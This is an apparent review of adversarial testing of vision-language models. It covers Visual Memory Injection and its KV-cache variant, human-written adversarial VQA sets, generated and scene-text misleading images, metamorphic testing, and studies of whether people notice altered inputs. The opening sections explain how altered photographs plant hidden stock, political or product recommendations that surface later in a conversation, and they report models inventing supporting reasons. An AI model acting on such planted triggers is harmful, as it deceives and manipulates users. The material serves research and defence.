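In the Visual Memory Injection attack of February 2026, Schlarmann and Hein used an altered photograph to make a model recommend a stock. The attack leaves the text unchanged, and the model has to answer normally until the user raises the attacker's chosen topic.

Making a picture trigger a planted answer later in a conversation is harder than forcing one wrong answer about it, because the attacker doesn't know what the user will discuss first. The attacker alters the picture using a form of projected gradient descent, searching for a change that makes the model answer the user's opening question normally but give the planted answer when the chosen topic comes up. The search also varies the length of the conversation in between, so that the attack doesn't depend on the topic coming up at a particular turn.

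Schlarmann and Hein tested the attack on three open models with seven to eight billion parameters, using 20 pictures of lesser-known landmarks and 20 everyday photographs. With the landmarks, they planted a recommendation to buy GameStop shares or vote for the National Freedom Party. With the everyday photographs, they planted a recommendation for a Motorola phone or an "Apple iCar", which doesn't exist.

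They count an attack as successful only if it meets two conditions:

- The reply on the chosen topic contains the planted name, without a refusal or a competing name.
- None of the earlier replies contains a word connected with the planted answer.

The score for a conversation is sₜ × s꜀, where sₜ is 1 if the picture produces the planted answer and 0 otherwise, and s꜀ is 1 if the picture causes no early leak and 0 otherwise. The combined success rate is the average score over all the pictures, and it can be much lower than the rate for either condition alone. For example, if 14 of 20 pictures produce the planted answer and 15 of 20 cause no early leak, between 9 and 14 pictures meet both conditions, depending on how much the two groups overlap. The combined rate is then between 45% and 70%.

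### How long does the attack last?

The search used conversations of up to 8 turns, and Schlarmann and Hein tested the pictures in conversations of up to 27. The model wrote all its own replies during the test, as it would in a live chat. The attack sometimes succeeded with every model and every planted answer, even with more than 10,000 tokens (words or parts of words) between the picture and the chosen topic. It also worked with two sets of questions not used in the search, one on mixed subjects and one about planning a holiday. Rewording the opening question and the question on the chosen topic made the attack succeed slightly less often. With only 20 pictures per set, each picture accounts for five percentage points, so small differences between models or topics mean little.

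To find out which parts of the method mattered, they compared four versions on Qwen3-VL, all planting the GameStop recommendation:

- A search for the planted answer alone failed almost completely after the first turn.
- Adding the normal opening answer helped in very short conversations.
- Adding a fixed conversation of eight turns helped considerably at all lengths.
- Varying the length of that conversation gave the best results, especially after several turns.

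The simplest version also leaked the planted answer into earlier replies most often. In all four versions, the share of conversations with a leak hardly changed as the conversation grew longer, so nearly all leaks happened early. A user who notices nothing odd in the first few replies is therefore unlikely to get a warning later.

The altered pictures also work on two further-trained versions of Qwen3-VL, one for Southeast Asian languages and one for medicine. Keeping the parameters of such a model secret may therefore give little protection if its base model is public, though the attacker still needs white-box access to that base model. Schlarmann and Hein limited every conversation to one image. A second image might weaken the influence of the first or make no difference. The test pictures measured only 224 by 224 pixels, far smaller than most photographs people share online.

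### A normal picture and a normal conversation

In Visual Memory Injection, the picture and the conversation both have to look normal, and one can look normal when the other doesn't. A user who can see a train will notice if the model describes a bus, even if the altered photograph looks perfect. The question about "their confront or their bodies" looks wrong, but the reply to it might seem normal.

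For a single answer, a tester can ask whether an observer would flag the altered input. For a conversation, the observer also sees the replies, and each one is another chance to become suspicious. If each of n replies independently has a probability p of arousing suspicion, the chance that none does is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If a user has a 1% chance of noticing an attack in each reply, the attack goes unnoticed through a conversation of 25 replies about 78% of the time. At 5% per reply, that falls to about 28%. An attack that slightly damages every reply may therefore go unnoticed in a short test but be noticed in a long chat.

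The combined success rate doesn't fully measure whether users would notice something wrong, because it checks earlier replies only for certain keywords. In one conversation the paper presents as a successful attack, the user asked how to organise an email inbox. The model said this was impossible with the picture, then gave some tips. In another, a user wanted an affordable holiday in Europe and the model recommended Seville, the city in the altered photograph. Neither reply mentions GameStop, so both count as normal, though at least the first would probably puzzle the user.

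Schlarmann and Hein asked the four people who checked their metric whether 28 of the earlier replies were helpful and appropriate, and they said yes in 95.2% of cases. If every reply independently had a 4.8% chance of being unhelpful, only about 29% of conversations with 25 such replies would have no unhelpful ones. The real share is probably higher, since bad replies may be concentrated in conversations about a few pictures. An unhelpful reply also doesn't necessarily make a user suspect an attack, because chatbots give unhelpful replies to unaltered pictures too. The study did not measure how often that happens, so it can't show how much the attack increased the rate of unhelpful replies.

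The planted answer can also reveal the attack. Without the attack, the tested models usually refuse to recommend a stock or a political party, so a firm recommendation might surprise a regular user. Some models supported the planted answer with invented reasons. Qwen2.5-VL, for instance, described the safety features and engine of the non-existent Apple car, which could persuade a trusting user. Other replies were less convincing. LLaVA-OneVision wrote that it had bought some GameStop shares earlier that day, but the metric still counts this reply as a success.

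The participants judged whether the replies showed the planted behaviour, not whether they would have suspected anything as users. The experiments therefore show that a model can stay on topic for many turns and then give a planted answer, but they do not measure how often that answer would deceive real users.

### Can the influence outlast the picture?

Many systems remove old material when a conversation becomes too long, and removing the picture stops the original attack. In *Visual Memory Attacks Can Persist Through The KV-Cache*, Dobre, Schwinn and colleagues (2026) blocked the model's access to the picture just before the chosen topic came up, and the attack's success rate fell to 0%. The original attack therefore seems to depend on the model still processing the picture when it writes the planted answer.

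But Dobre and colleagues also found that an attacker can design a picture to keep influencing the model after the picture is deleted. A model stores intermediate results for each token of a conversation in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to calculate them again. The results for the text that follows a picture can contain traces of the picture, and many systems keep these results after they delete the picture. When they designed the altered pictures to use these traces, the combined success rate on Qwen3-VL was about 80% to 90% for the stock and party recommendations and 40% to 60% for the car and phone.

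The first version of this attack often damaged the model's ordinary replies. A revised version kept those replies close to the ones the model gives with an unaltered picture. When the picture remained available until the chosen topic came up, another language model's rating of the ordinary replies in the phone conversations rose from 0.46 to 0.92. The attack succeeded on the chosen topics about as often as before, even though the conversation looked more normal.

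In a further test, Dobre and colleagues kept a conversation's text the same and swapped only the stored results. The attack worked when those results came from the altered picture and failed when they came from the original. The planted answer therefore depends on the system keeping these results, and recalculating them from the text alone should prevent it. Two conversations can also have identical text until the chosen topic comes up and then lead to different answers, so a reader could not tell them apart before then.

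## Can failures be found with inputs that are natural from the start?

The attacks described so far alter an ordinary question, picture or recording, so the tester has to hide the change. Testers can instead use inputs that nobody has altered, such as a real photograph and a question that a person wrote about it. This leaves no change for people to notice, but the tester can't compare the result with an original that the model got right. A wrong answer may therefore show only that the question is hard, and the tester has to establish the right answer from scratch.

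### Questions written to defeat a model

In June 2021, two groups published collections of questions that a model had answered incorrectly. Both had hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to ask a model questions about a photograph until it gave a wrong answer.

In *Human-Adversarial Visual Question Answering*, Sheng, Singh and colleagues (2021) asked workers to write questions about pictures that a model would answer wrongly. The model had won a 2020 competition on the VQA v2 dataset. Workers saw its answer immediately and tried again if it was right. Two other workers then checked that the answer was wrong and the question was valid, and a third settled disagreements. A question was valid if it required the picture and the picture was enough to answer it. This ruled out "What is the capital of USA?", which can be answered without the picture, and "What is the person doing?" when nobody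 is in the picture. Ten people then answered each question.

The workers claimed that 43.7% of their 75,669 questions made the model fail. The checkers confirmed failures for 37.7% of the questions, leaving about one claimed failure in seven unconfirmed. The 28,522 confirmed questions form the dataset AdVQA.

For *Adversarial VQA*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2021) collected questions in three rounds. They picked one of three models at random for each question, so that workers would not exploit the peculiarities of a single model. After each of the first two rounds, they retrained the models on the new questions and let workers attack them again. Retraining gave little protection. The models failed on 35.2% of the workers' questions in the first round, 49.0% in the second and 34.4% in the third, which added pictures from films and social media.

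The table compares accuracy on ordinary VQA v2 questions with accuracy on the new ones.

| Study | Who answered | Ordinary questions | Questions written to defeat a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheng and colleagues | People | 80.8% | 91.2% |
| Sheng and colleagues | Competition winner, attacked copy | 73.6% | 10.3% |
| Sheng and colleagues | Competition winner, trained again | 71.4% | 26.6% |
| Sheng and colleagues | VisualBERT | 70.4% | 28.7% |
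| Li, Lei and colleagues | UNITER-B | 72.7% | 18.8% |
| Li, Lei and colleagues | BUTD | 67.6% | 19.7% |

Selection explains part of the gap, because every question in the right-hand column had already caused some model to fail. But the workers never attacked VisualBERT or BUTD, and these models also did badly, so most of the weaknesses seem to be common to models of that time. The two copies of the competition winner differ only in their training run, so the 16-point difference between them suggests that some questions exploited weaknesses specific to one copy.

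The attacked copy should have scored zero but scored 10.3%, because a model gets a third of a point for each of the ten people whose answer it matches, up to one point. On questions where all ten people agreed, its accuracy was about 0.1%. Some of the supposed failures were therefore on questions where people disagreed.

Li, Lei and colleagues also trained a version of UNITER-B that received only the questions. On ordinary questions, adding the pictures raised accuracy from 45.8% to 72.7%. The pictures barely helped on the questions people wrote to defeat the model. Over the three rounds of those questions, the version without pictures scored 17.8%, 17.0% and 21.3%, and the version with pictures scored 17.9%, 18.6% and 20.2%.

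Workers soon learned what the models were bad at. In samples of 300 questions from each round, the share that involved counting rose from 23% to 30% and then 35%. Other common subjects were writing in the picture, small or partly hidden objects, and relations between objects.

People also did much better than automatic rewording. The workers succeeded with 38.1% of their questions. When Li, Lei and colleagues applied TextFooler to questions about 5,000 pictures, it succeeded on 1.4% of the questions, and the paraphrase rules by Ribeiro and colleagues succeeded on 11.6%. A third method succeeded on 88.6% of the questions it attacked, but it attacked only those of more than ten words and skipped 94.8% of the total. However, the workers could ask about anything in the picture and mostly found abilities that the models lacked, while TextFooler had to keep the meaning of an existing question and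 tested whether the models were sensitive to wording.

### How do newer models do?

The later *FRAMES-VQA* (Huang, Maneechotesuwan and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google's PaliGemma-3B, after training on ordinary VQA questions, answered 49.8% of AdVQA questions correctly. That is about 20 points better than most of the 2021 models but far below the 91.2% that people achieved. On ordinary questions, PaliGemma scored 86.3%. It has only three billion parameters, so the largest models of 2026 probably do better. The AdVQA questions were selected against a model from 2020, so for later models they are hard but no longer adversarial in the original sense.

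Keeping such a test adversarial requires new questions. *WorldBench* (2026) required annotators to show that at least one of four current models got their question wrong. This is a fairly weak requirement, since the other three may have answered correctly.

Models still have difficulty counting. *PhysCount* (2026) tests whether models count real objects or mere appearances, and Gemini 3.7 Flash's counts were off by an average of 1.4 to 2.7 across its four parts. Other weaknesses vary more between models. *CDH-Bench* (2026) compares pictures that agree with common sense with pictures that contradict it. On yes-or-no questions, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 93.3% to 63.7%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose from 87.7% to 90.3%. On multiple-choice questions, Gemini also lost about seven points. A user would probably notice something odd about pictures that contradict common sense, even when they have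 a clear right answer.

### Selecting natural pictures and questions

*NaturalBench* (2024) uses ordinary photographs and needs much less human work than the 2021 collections. It searched a large set of captioned photographs for pairs where two older models matched one picture with the other's caption. ChatGPT then used the captions to write questions meant to have different answers for the two pictures. Two people had to agree on every answer, and they rejected questions such as "Is the motorcyclist wearing a red and white uniform?" when the answer was yes for both pictures.

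Each NaturalBench item combines two pictures with two questions, and a model gets a point only if all four answers are right. A model that ignores the pictures will always fail, because it gives the same answer for both. People scored above 90%, more than 50 points ahead of GPT-4o. Models score lower under this rule than on single questions. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered about 79% of NaturalBench questions correctly in the rewording test by Rosenfeld and colleagues. If its errors were independent, it would get all four answers right on only 39% of items (0.79⁴ ≈ 0.39).

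*AUDITA* (Kabir, Kurdydyk et al., 2026) contains 9,690 questions about audio recordings, most of them from quizzes. People recruited from quiz communities answered 32.1% correctly in their own words, while 18 models averaged less than 9%. Since people got about two thirds of the answers wrong, the questions are better described as hard than as adversarial. With four options to choose from, people scored 60.2% and the models 15.7%, which is below the 25% expected from guessing. The models may have had trouble with the answer format, or the wrong options may have been especially misleading.

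Kabir and colleagues used item response theory, a method from educational testing, to find bad questions. In its usual form, the probability of a right answer is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the ability of the person or model, b is the difficulty of the question and a is its discrimination, or how well it separates high ability from low. In the tests without options, the average ability was about 0 for people and −2.9 for models. With b = 0 and a = 1, people would answer correctly 50% of the time and models 5%. With a = 0.2, models would reach 36%, so the question would hardly distinguish them from people. Low discrimination is often a sign of a faulty question, such as "What animal is making the sound?" about a recording of both a bird and a dog.

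Even a few wrong labels matter in a search for failures, because a correct answer counts as a failure when the label is wrong. In *PVFH-Bench* (2026), a check confirmed 95.3% of a sample of labels stating that an object was in the picture. If 5% of the labels are wrong and a model makes genuine mistakes on 5% of questions, about half of its apparent failures will be labelling errors. Expert annotators reduce this problem but don't remove it. In *MVI-Bench* (2025), a set of misleading pictures with questions written by trained experts, reviewers still disagreed about roughly 5% of the items.

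### Letting a model write the questions

A language model can write questions much faster than people can, but the easiest way to get a wrong answer is to ask about something the picture doesn't show. *FuzzingRL* (2026), which trains a language model to write questions that make vision-language models fail, therefore reports both a fooling rate, the share of questions that GPT-4o gets wrong, and an unanswerable rate, the share that people cannot answer from the picture. It also checks that the question-writing model doesn't keep asking the same question. *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) extended this kind of automatic search to models such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro.

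A generated conversation also has to resemble a real one. In *Contextualized Evaluation of Vision Language Models through Dynamic, Multi-turn Interactions* (2026), people ranked three generated conversations about the same picture by realism, regardless of whether the model's replies were correct. Other annotators received instructions about the errors in the replies. Separating the two judgements matters because a wrong answer can make a natural question look strange.

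### Pictures generated to be misread

A tester can also generate the picture. Image generators called diffusion models start with random noise and remove it in small steps, following a text description. At each step, the tester can estimate the finished picture, check how the tested model would classify it and push the generator towards a wrong answer. In a version that Jiang, McDonagh and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack*, describe, the generator would normally subtract an amount v from the noisy picture at each step. The attack changes this to

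v′ = v + λσ · g / RMS(g).

Here g is the change that would most reduce the probability of the chosen wrong answer, so subtracting it makes that answer more likely. The number λ sets the strength of this adjustment, σ is the amount of noise left, and RMS(g) is the root mean square of g. Dividing g by RMS(g) keeps the size of the adjustment from depending on the size of g.

A push towards "ambulance" may also change the picture's true content, either by deforming the teapot it is supposed to show or by drawing an actual ambulance. Jiang, McDonagh and colleagues found that an earlier method, NatADiff, deformed the subject. When they strengthened its push, its success rate rose from 32% to 99%, but the share of cases in which a detection program found the subject both with and without the attack fell from 68% to 51%.

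They solve this by adding a second, less prominent object, which they call a carrier, to the background. Because the push has a fixed overall size, the carrier absorbs part of it. Suppose the parts of g that affect the subject and the rest of the picture have sizes 3 and 4. The subject then receives 3/√(3² + 4²) = 60% of the push. If a carrier adds a part of size 12, the subject's share falls to 3/√(3² + 4² + 12²), or about 23%. This assumes that the carrier leaves the other two parts unchanged. Even with a smaller push, the finished subject may still look wrong.

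The experiments used 20 subjects, such as toys and pets, and 30 wrong answers. With a strong push, the attack always fooled the image classifier it was built on, with or without a carrier. The score for how well the subject's appearance was preserved, where 1 means it looks unchanged, was 0.79 without a carrier and up to 0.98 with one.

The results on other classifiers are less convincing. The chosen wrong answer was among their top five guesses in only 2% of cases without a carrier, and in 3% to 7% with a carrier from a different category. The rate reached 34% to 55% only when the carrier belonged to the target category, for instance when the picture really contained an ambulance, so that a classifier reporting one was partly right. The carrier does not fully explain the results on the original classifier, because the attack usually succeeded even when the clean picture with the carrier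 had not produced the wrong answer. But in one of the three versions of the attack, painting the carrier white undid 53% of the successes.

People named the intended subject as the main content of 5,398 of the 5,400 pictures. However, they had to choose one main subject from four labels, so they could not report that the picture also showed an ambulance. This matters for a dialog model, which Jiang, McDonagh and colleagues did not test, because "an ambulance" is the wrong answer to "What is the main object?" but "yes" is the right answer to "Is there an ambulance?"

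Software testers have found the same problem with other generators. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2023) examined five generators on three image-classification tasks with the help of 220 people. In automatic checks, 84% of the generated inputs passed as valid, meaning recognisable as the kind of input the classifier should handle. But valid inputs did not always keep their expected label. For example, a generator may turn a handwritten 4 into an unreadable blot, which is invalid, or into a clear 9, which is valid but no longer matches its label. If the classifier correctly calls it a 9, the test would still record a failure. The automatic checks matched human judgments in only 78% of cases, so they can't replace a human check.

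### Misleading text in the scene

Many of the 2021 questions worked because the models could not read. Misleading text in a picture works for the opposite reason, because the model reads a word and gives it more weight than the rest of the picture. Suppose a red van has "Blue Line Couriers" painted on its side. A person asked for the colour of the van says red, while a model might output blue. People can see the lettering but have no reason to suspect it, because vans often carry company names.

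To fit a scene, the text has to be on a surface that usually carries writing, such as a shop front, a poster or a vehicle. Its words should suit the place, and its size, perspective and lighting should match the surroundings. *SceneTAP*, a method presented in 2025, uses a language model to analyse the scene and select the text and its position. A diffusion model then draws the text there. The method misled GPT-4o and other models, and it still worked after its developers printed the text, placed it in real scenes and photographed the results.

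Other tests place text on an image without fitting it into the scene. The collections used in *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) include ordinary photographs with confusing labels added digitally. These photographs can show that a model relies too much on text, but a user would probably notice a stray caption across a picture of a dog.

The text can also change the right answer. If someone hangs a "Pharmacy" sign over a bakery and asks what kind of shop it is, people may answer "a pharmacy" too. The test is valid only if the rest of the picture makes the right answer clear.

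### Testing without a known answer

All these methods need somebody to establish the right answer. Metamorphic testing, a technique from software engineering, avoids this by comparing two answers. The tester chooses a change T to the input and a rule that the answers F(x) and F(T(x)) must obey. In the simplest case, the rule is

F(T(x)) = F(x).

If the two answers differ, at least one is wrong, even if the tester doesn't know which. So if 10% of pairs differ, at least 5% of all answers are wrong.

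In a visual dialog, a user might ask "What colour is the bus?" and then "Is it moving?" The tester repeats the conversation but replaces the second question with "Is the bus moving?" The two answers should agree, as long as the picture shows only one bus and the model's first reply has not mentioned something else that "it" could mean. If they disagree, the model probably failed to connect "it" with the bus.

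Tests that reword a question follow the same principle. *Cycle Consistency for Robust Visual Question Answering* (2019) gives an example in which a model answered four versions of "What is in the basket?" with "banana", "remote", "paper" and "pizza". The four questions mean the same thing, so most of these answers must be wrong, whatever the image shows.

The rule can also require the answer to change. Huang and colleagues used two sets of photographs from which software had removed an object. The object was irrelevant to the question in the first set and relevant in the second. PaliGemma-3B answered 94.4% of the questions correctly in the first set and 69.4% in the second. The second set may contain harder questions, but it can expose a model that repeats a likely answer without using the image, which a test that only requires equal answers cannot do.

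In metamorphic testing, the tester still has to be sure that the change affects the correct answer as the rule assumes. *Measuring CLEVRness* (2022) tested this with computer-generated scenes of simple objects, which a program rearranged to make models fail. In a small experiment, people who compared the scenes before and after recognised 91% of the cases in which the answer had stayed the same and 95% of those in which it had changed. Street photographs would probably cause more disagreement.

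### Comparing the approaches

The approaches differ greatly in how much human time they take. Sheng and colleagues' workers needed an average of 226 seconds to find each confirmed failure, or about 1,800 hours for the whole dataset, not counting the time of the checkers and the ten people who answered each question. Li, Lei and colleagues report only 61 seconds per confirmed question.

| Approach | Cost | Coverage | Validity | Can a failure be traced to one cause? |
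|---|---|---|---|---|
| People write questions | High | Anything people think of asking | Good after checking | Rarely, as there is no similar question that the model got right |
| Selected natural pairs | Moderate | Details that captions mention | Good after checking | Partly, as the two pictures usually differ in several ways |
| Generated pictures | Mostly computing, plus human checks | Very broad | Weak without human checks | Rarely, as much of the picture may change |
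| Text in the scene | Low to moderate | Only errors caused by reading | Good if the text does not affect the right answer | Yes, by removing the text |
| Metamorphic pairs | Low once the rule exists | Any suitable picture, but only inconsistent answers | Depends on the rule | Often, as only one thing changes |

Human-written questions are probably the best way to discover an unexpected weakness, and metamorphic pairs are better for finding its cause. For example, if people find that a model miscounts dogs in crowded parks, a tester can remove the crowd from the picture and ask again. If the model now counts correctly, the crowd probably caused the error. If it still miscounts, the tester can remove one dog and check whether the answer goes down by one.

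## Do people notice the altered inputs?

An ordinary photograph with a human-written question contains no change to notice. Researchers have to ask people what they notice in altered questions and pictures, and different researchers have asked very different things. Most people think that replacing one word in a question about a picture leaves the answer the same. People who know that some of the texts or pictures they see are altered find more of them than they would by guessing, but still miss many. There is very little evidence about users who have no reason to be suspicious.

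### Ratings of altered questions

Yu and Rieser had Amazon Mechanical Turk workers rate 198 questions that BERT-Attack had altered, with three workers for each rating. They judged how close each altered question was in meaning to the original, how grammatical it was and whether the original answer was still correct.

Workers rated how similar the two questions were in meaning, from 1 (completely different) to 4 (exactly the same). The average was 3.564 when they saw only the questions and 3.518 when they also saw the picture. The instructions gave "color" and "colour" as the example for a 4 and suggested that little besides spelling changes would qualify. The example for a 3 was changing "stores" to "retailers". Switches between British and American spelling made up 34.9% of the altered questions. If all of those received a 4, the other altered questions averaged about 3.3 without the picture.

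Spelling changes also raised the grammar ratings, which averaged 4.429 on a scale from 1 to 5. A 5 meant that the question was perfect and could have come from a native speaker.

| Type of change | Share of questions | Average grammar rating |
|---|---|---|
| British or American spelling | 34.9% | 4.92 |
| Synonym or near-synonym | 34.3% | 4.42 |
| Singular or plural | 19.7% | 3.97 |
| Comparative or superlative | 4.0% | 4.21 |
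| Other, such as "sunny" to "sun" | 7.1% | 3.45 |

Without the spelling changes, the average would be about 4.16. Yu and Rieser report no ratings for the original questions, some of which already contain mistakes, such as "Is there buildings?" So it is unclear how much of the shortfall from 5 is due to the attack.

For the third judgement, workers saw the picture, the altered question and the original answer. They called the answer correct in 82.0% of cases and incorrect in 9.6%, and were unsure in the rest. By majority vote among the three workers, the answer was still correct for 86.4% of the questions. This is fairly good evidence of validity. The true share may be higher, because a single person wrote each original answer and some of those answers were probably wrong before the attack.

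Yu and Rieser did not ask the workers whether a question looked altered. The grammar rating comes closest to a test of naturalness, and it suggests that a British spelling would rarely arouse suspicion, while replacing "sunny" with "sun" might. Yu and Rieser draw two conclusions that are hard to reconcile, and their study tested neither. They write in their introduction that human evaluators can identify an attack from its context, but they conclude in their results that attacks mostly remain undetected.

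A tester can also check validity by having people do the task themselves. In *Search-Based Testing of Modality Sensitivity in Vision Language Models* (2026), participants saw an altered picture with the exact prompt the model received. They drew boxes around the requested objects, or rejected the task because the picture or prompt was unclear. The 62 accepted sets of 48 pictures gave 2,976 judgements. This design is stricter than asking people to approve someone else's answer, but it also does not measure whether they notice the alterations.

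### The fireplace and the furnace

Both a fireplace and a furnace can heat a house, but the average meaning rating for "furnace" as a substitute fell from 2.33 to 1.67 when workers were shown the photograph of a living room. This is weak evidence that pictures help people notice poor synonyms, because only three workers rated each question and their combined rating fell by just two points, from 7 to 5. The average difference over all 198 questions was only 0.046 points, which could be due to chance. Yu and Rieser call the effect of the picture relatively small.

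### Readers who look for altered text

Dyrmishi and colleagues asked 378 participants directly whether reviews had been altered. They recruited 200 of them through Prolific, a website for paid research studies, and the rest through LinkedIn, university networks and similar channels. Nine attacks, including TextFooler and BERT-Attack, had altered film and service reviews of up to 50 words. Each participant first read five altered reviews and five unrelated originals, one at a time, and decided whether each was positive or negative and whether a human had written it or a computer had altered it.

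Participants correctly labelled 71.86% of the altered reviews and 88.78% of the originals, so the attacks account for about 17 percentage points of the error rate. Accuracy varied widely between attacks. For BAE and CLARE, participants labelled only 55.4% of the reviews correctly, little better than guessing. For TextFooler, they labelled 85.9% correctly, which was not significantly different from the originals.

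People nevertheless suspected that 61.5% of the TextFooler reviews had been altered, so a text can keep its correct label and still look altered. Rates of suspicion ranged from 46.5% to 68.5% across the attacks.

Even when readers suspected that a computer had altered a review, they picked out only 45.28% of the words that an attack had replaced. They found 52.38% in another part of the questionnaire, where they knew how many words to look for. Unclear meaning seems to have been an important clue. People suspected 86.8% of the altered reviews whose meaning they rated "not clear" and 25.5% of those they rated "very clear". People with professional English spotted 64.6% of the altered reviews, while native speakers and people with limited English both spotted less than 58%.

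Grammar probably mattered too, although Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that it did not. In their table, people suspected 73.0% of the altered reviews without grammar errors but only 44.6% of those with errors. However, they had asked people whether a text respected the rules of grammar, so "yes" meant no errors. They appear to have treated "yes" as meaning that errors were present, which would swap the two figures.

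The results for individual attacks support the suspicion that the "yes" and "no" answers were swapped. As the paper presents them, people found errors least often in BERT-Attack reviews (23.7%), but when they could compare reviews with the originals, they found new errors most often in BERT-Attack reviews (55.4%). If the answers were swapped, these results are consistent, and people were more suspicious of ungrammatical reviews. A swap would also explain the odd finding that people reported fewer errors as more words changed.

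Morris and colleagues had asked a similar question three years earlier, using short film reviews altered by TextFooler. Workers correctly identified 570 of 1,000 altered reviews and mistook 186 of 1,000 originals for altered ones, for an overall accuracy of 69.2%. After the researchers tightened the attack's filters for meaning and grammar, accuracy fell to 58.8%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

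In a separate task, workers saw the original and altered reviews side by side, with the differences highlighted. They rated how strongly they agreed, on a five-point scale, that the changes preserved the meaning. TextFooler's changes averaged 3.28, close to "not sure", and changes made by a genetic algorithm attack averaged 2.70. Morris and colleagues had proposed that acceptable changes should average at least 4.

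### Why the text studies disagree

The largest disagreement is about BERT-Attack. On scales from 1 to 4, people gave its changes an average meaning score of 3.56 in Yu and Rieser's study and 2.07 in the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues.

Part of the reason is how much text changed. Yu and Rieser replaced about one word per question, often with just another spelling. Dyrmishi and colleagues included reviews with up to 40% of the words replaced, and spread the amount of change evenly across that range. A 50-word review could contain up to 20 replacements, any of which might look wrong. People were more suspicious of reviews with more changed words.

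Whether an alteration changes the correct answer also depends on the task. An attack that tries to make a model classify a positive review as negative tends to replace the words that express praise. Morris and colleagues give an example in which TextFooler changed a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". A reader could reasonably consider the altered review negative. In visual dialog, the answer depends on what the picture shows, so replacing a word in the question with a near-synonym usually doesn't change the answer.

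The wording of the rating question also affects the ratings. People tend to call two sentences similar when they share most of their words, even if their meanings differ, Morris and colleagues warn. Morris and colleagues therefore asked raters whether the changes preserved the meaning. Yu and Rieser asked how similar the two meanings were, which may have produced more generous ratings.

The two studies' validity results are much closer than these meaning scores suggest. In Yu and Rieser's study, people accepted the original answer for 82.0% of the altered questions. In the other study, people labelled 71.86% of the altered reviews correctly, which is about 81% of their accuracy on the original reviews (88.78%). The tasks are too different for the similarity between 82% and 81% to mean much, but the results give little reason to think that the studies contradict each other on validity.

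### Altered photographs

The attacks on commercial vision-language models used pixel budgets that might allow visible changes, and Zhao and colleagues tested this for M-Attack-V2. Participants saw 50 pictures in random order, 25 altered and 25 untouched, and labelled each as "perturbed" or "clean". They labelled 42% of the altered pictures and 2% of the untouched ones as perturbed at ε = 16, and 27.4% and 6.9% at ε = 8. These are averages over ten groups. Zhao and colleagues don't give the group sizes and call the study small.

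It might seem from these figures that altered pictures are harder to spot than altered reviews, of which people flagged about 60%. But the viewers were also much more reluctant to raise an alarm. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, offers a way to separate the ability to tell two things apart from the readiness to say so. It assumes that every input gives the observer an impression of oddness, which varies from one input to the next along a bell curve. Altered inputs seem odder on average, and the observer flags anything above a personal limit. The distance between the averages of the two curves, measured in standard deviations, is the sensitivity

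d′ = z(H) − z(F).

Here H is the share of altered inputs that the observer flags, F is the share of unaltered inputs flagged by mistake, and z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the values below it. For the pictures at ε = 16,

d′ = z(0.42) − z(0.02) = −0.20 − (−2.05) = 1.85.

At ε = 8,

d′ = z(0.274) − z(0.069) = −0.60 − (−1.48) = 0.88.

A d′ of zero means the observer cannot tell altered inputs from ordinary ones. The last column of the table gives the highest accuracy an observer with that d′ could reach if half the inputs were altered.

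| Study | Inputs | Altered inputs flagged | Unaltered inputs flagged | d′ | Best accuracy in an even mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Film reviews, TextFooler | 57.0% | 18.6% | 1.07 | 70% |
| Dyrmishi and colleagues | Reviews, nine attacks | 60.3% | 21.4% | 1.05 | 70% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Photographs, ε = 16 | 42% | 2% | 1.85 | 82% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Photographs, ε = 8 | 27.4% | 6.9% | 0.88 | 67% |

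The two text studies agree almost exactly, and for TextFooler alone the second gives a d′ of 1.08. At ε = 16, people were clearly better at detecting altered photographs than altered reviews, even though they flagged a smaller share of the altered photographs. If the viewers had flagged 21.4% of the unaltered photographs, as the readers did with unaltered reviews, the same d′ values would imply that they caught about 86% of the altered photographs at ε = 16 and 54% at ε = 8. So 58% of the altered photographs went unflagged at ε = 16 partly because the viewers were cautious about flagging any photograph.

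The d′ of 1.85 is imprecise. With 25 untouched pictures per viewer, a false-alarm rate of 2% is one mistake for every two viewers. The rate varied between the groups by about 1.6 percentage points. Lowering or raising the 2% rate by that much, to 0.4% or 3.6%, would change d′ to about 2.5 or 1.6.

### How often is an alarm correct?

In Zhao and colleagues' study, half the pictures were altered, so 95% of the flags at ε = 16 were correct. As with altered reviews, the share would be far smaller if altered pictures were rare, as they presumably are outside the laboratory. Suppose that one picture in 1,000 is altered and that people flag pictures at the same rates as in the study. Among 100,000 pictures, they would flag

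- 42 of the 100 altered pictures (100 × 0.42), and
- 1,998 of the 99,900 untouched ones (99,900 × 0.02).

Only 42 of the 2,040 flags (about 2%) would be correct. At ε = 8, about 27 of 6,920 (0.4%) would be. For each altered picture a person correctly suspected, they would have wrongly suspected dozens or hundreds of others, and they might reasonably stop trusting their suspicions.

Several viewers of the same picture could do better than one. If two people independently flagged a picture at ε = 16, the chance that it was altered would rise from 2% to about 31%. The real figure would probably be lower, because a picture that looks odd for an unrelated reason, such as heavy compression, may look odd to both.

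False alarms also occur in tests done in person, so careless online workers are not the only cause. For *Transferable Attack against Face Swapping in an Extended Space* (2026), participants judged pictures in the same room and on the same monitor, after a researcher had explained the task and let them practise. Still, 7.4% of their ratings for untouched pictures were a 4 or a 5, which apparently stood for conspicuous changes. This is close to the 6.9% in Zhao and colleagues' test at ε = 8.

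### A ranking that looks like a detection rate

In Zhao and colleagues' second study, ten participants each saw 40 pictures, ten from each of four attacks, all with a budget of 16. All 40 were altered, but the researchers told the participants that exactly half were and asked them to pick the 20 that looked most altered. They picked 84% of the pictures made with AnyAttack, 54% of those made with SSA-CWA, 30% of those made with M-Attack and 32% of those made with M-Attack-V2. Because participants had to pick half the pictures, these percentages show only how noticeable the attacks were relative to each other.

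Participants had to mark exactly 20 of the 40 pictures, even if they noticed changes in all of them, so the four percentages had to average 50%. M-Attack-V2's 32% therefore means that its pictures usually looked less altered than those of AnyAttack and SSA-CWA, but participants may also have noticed changes in the other 68%.

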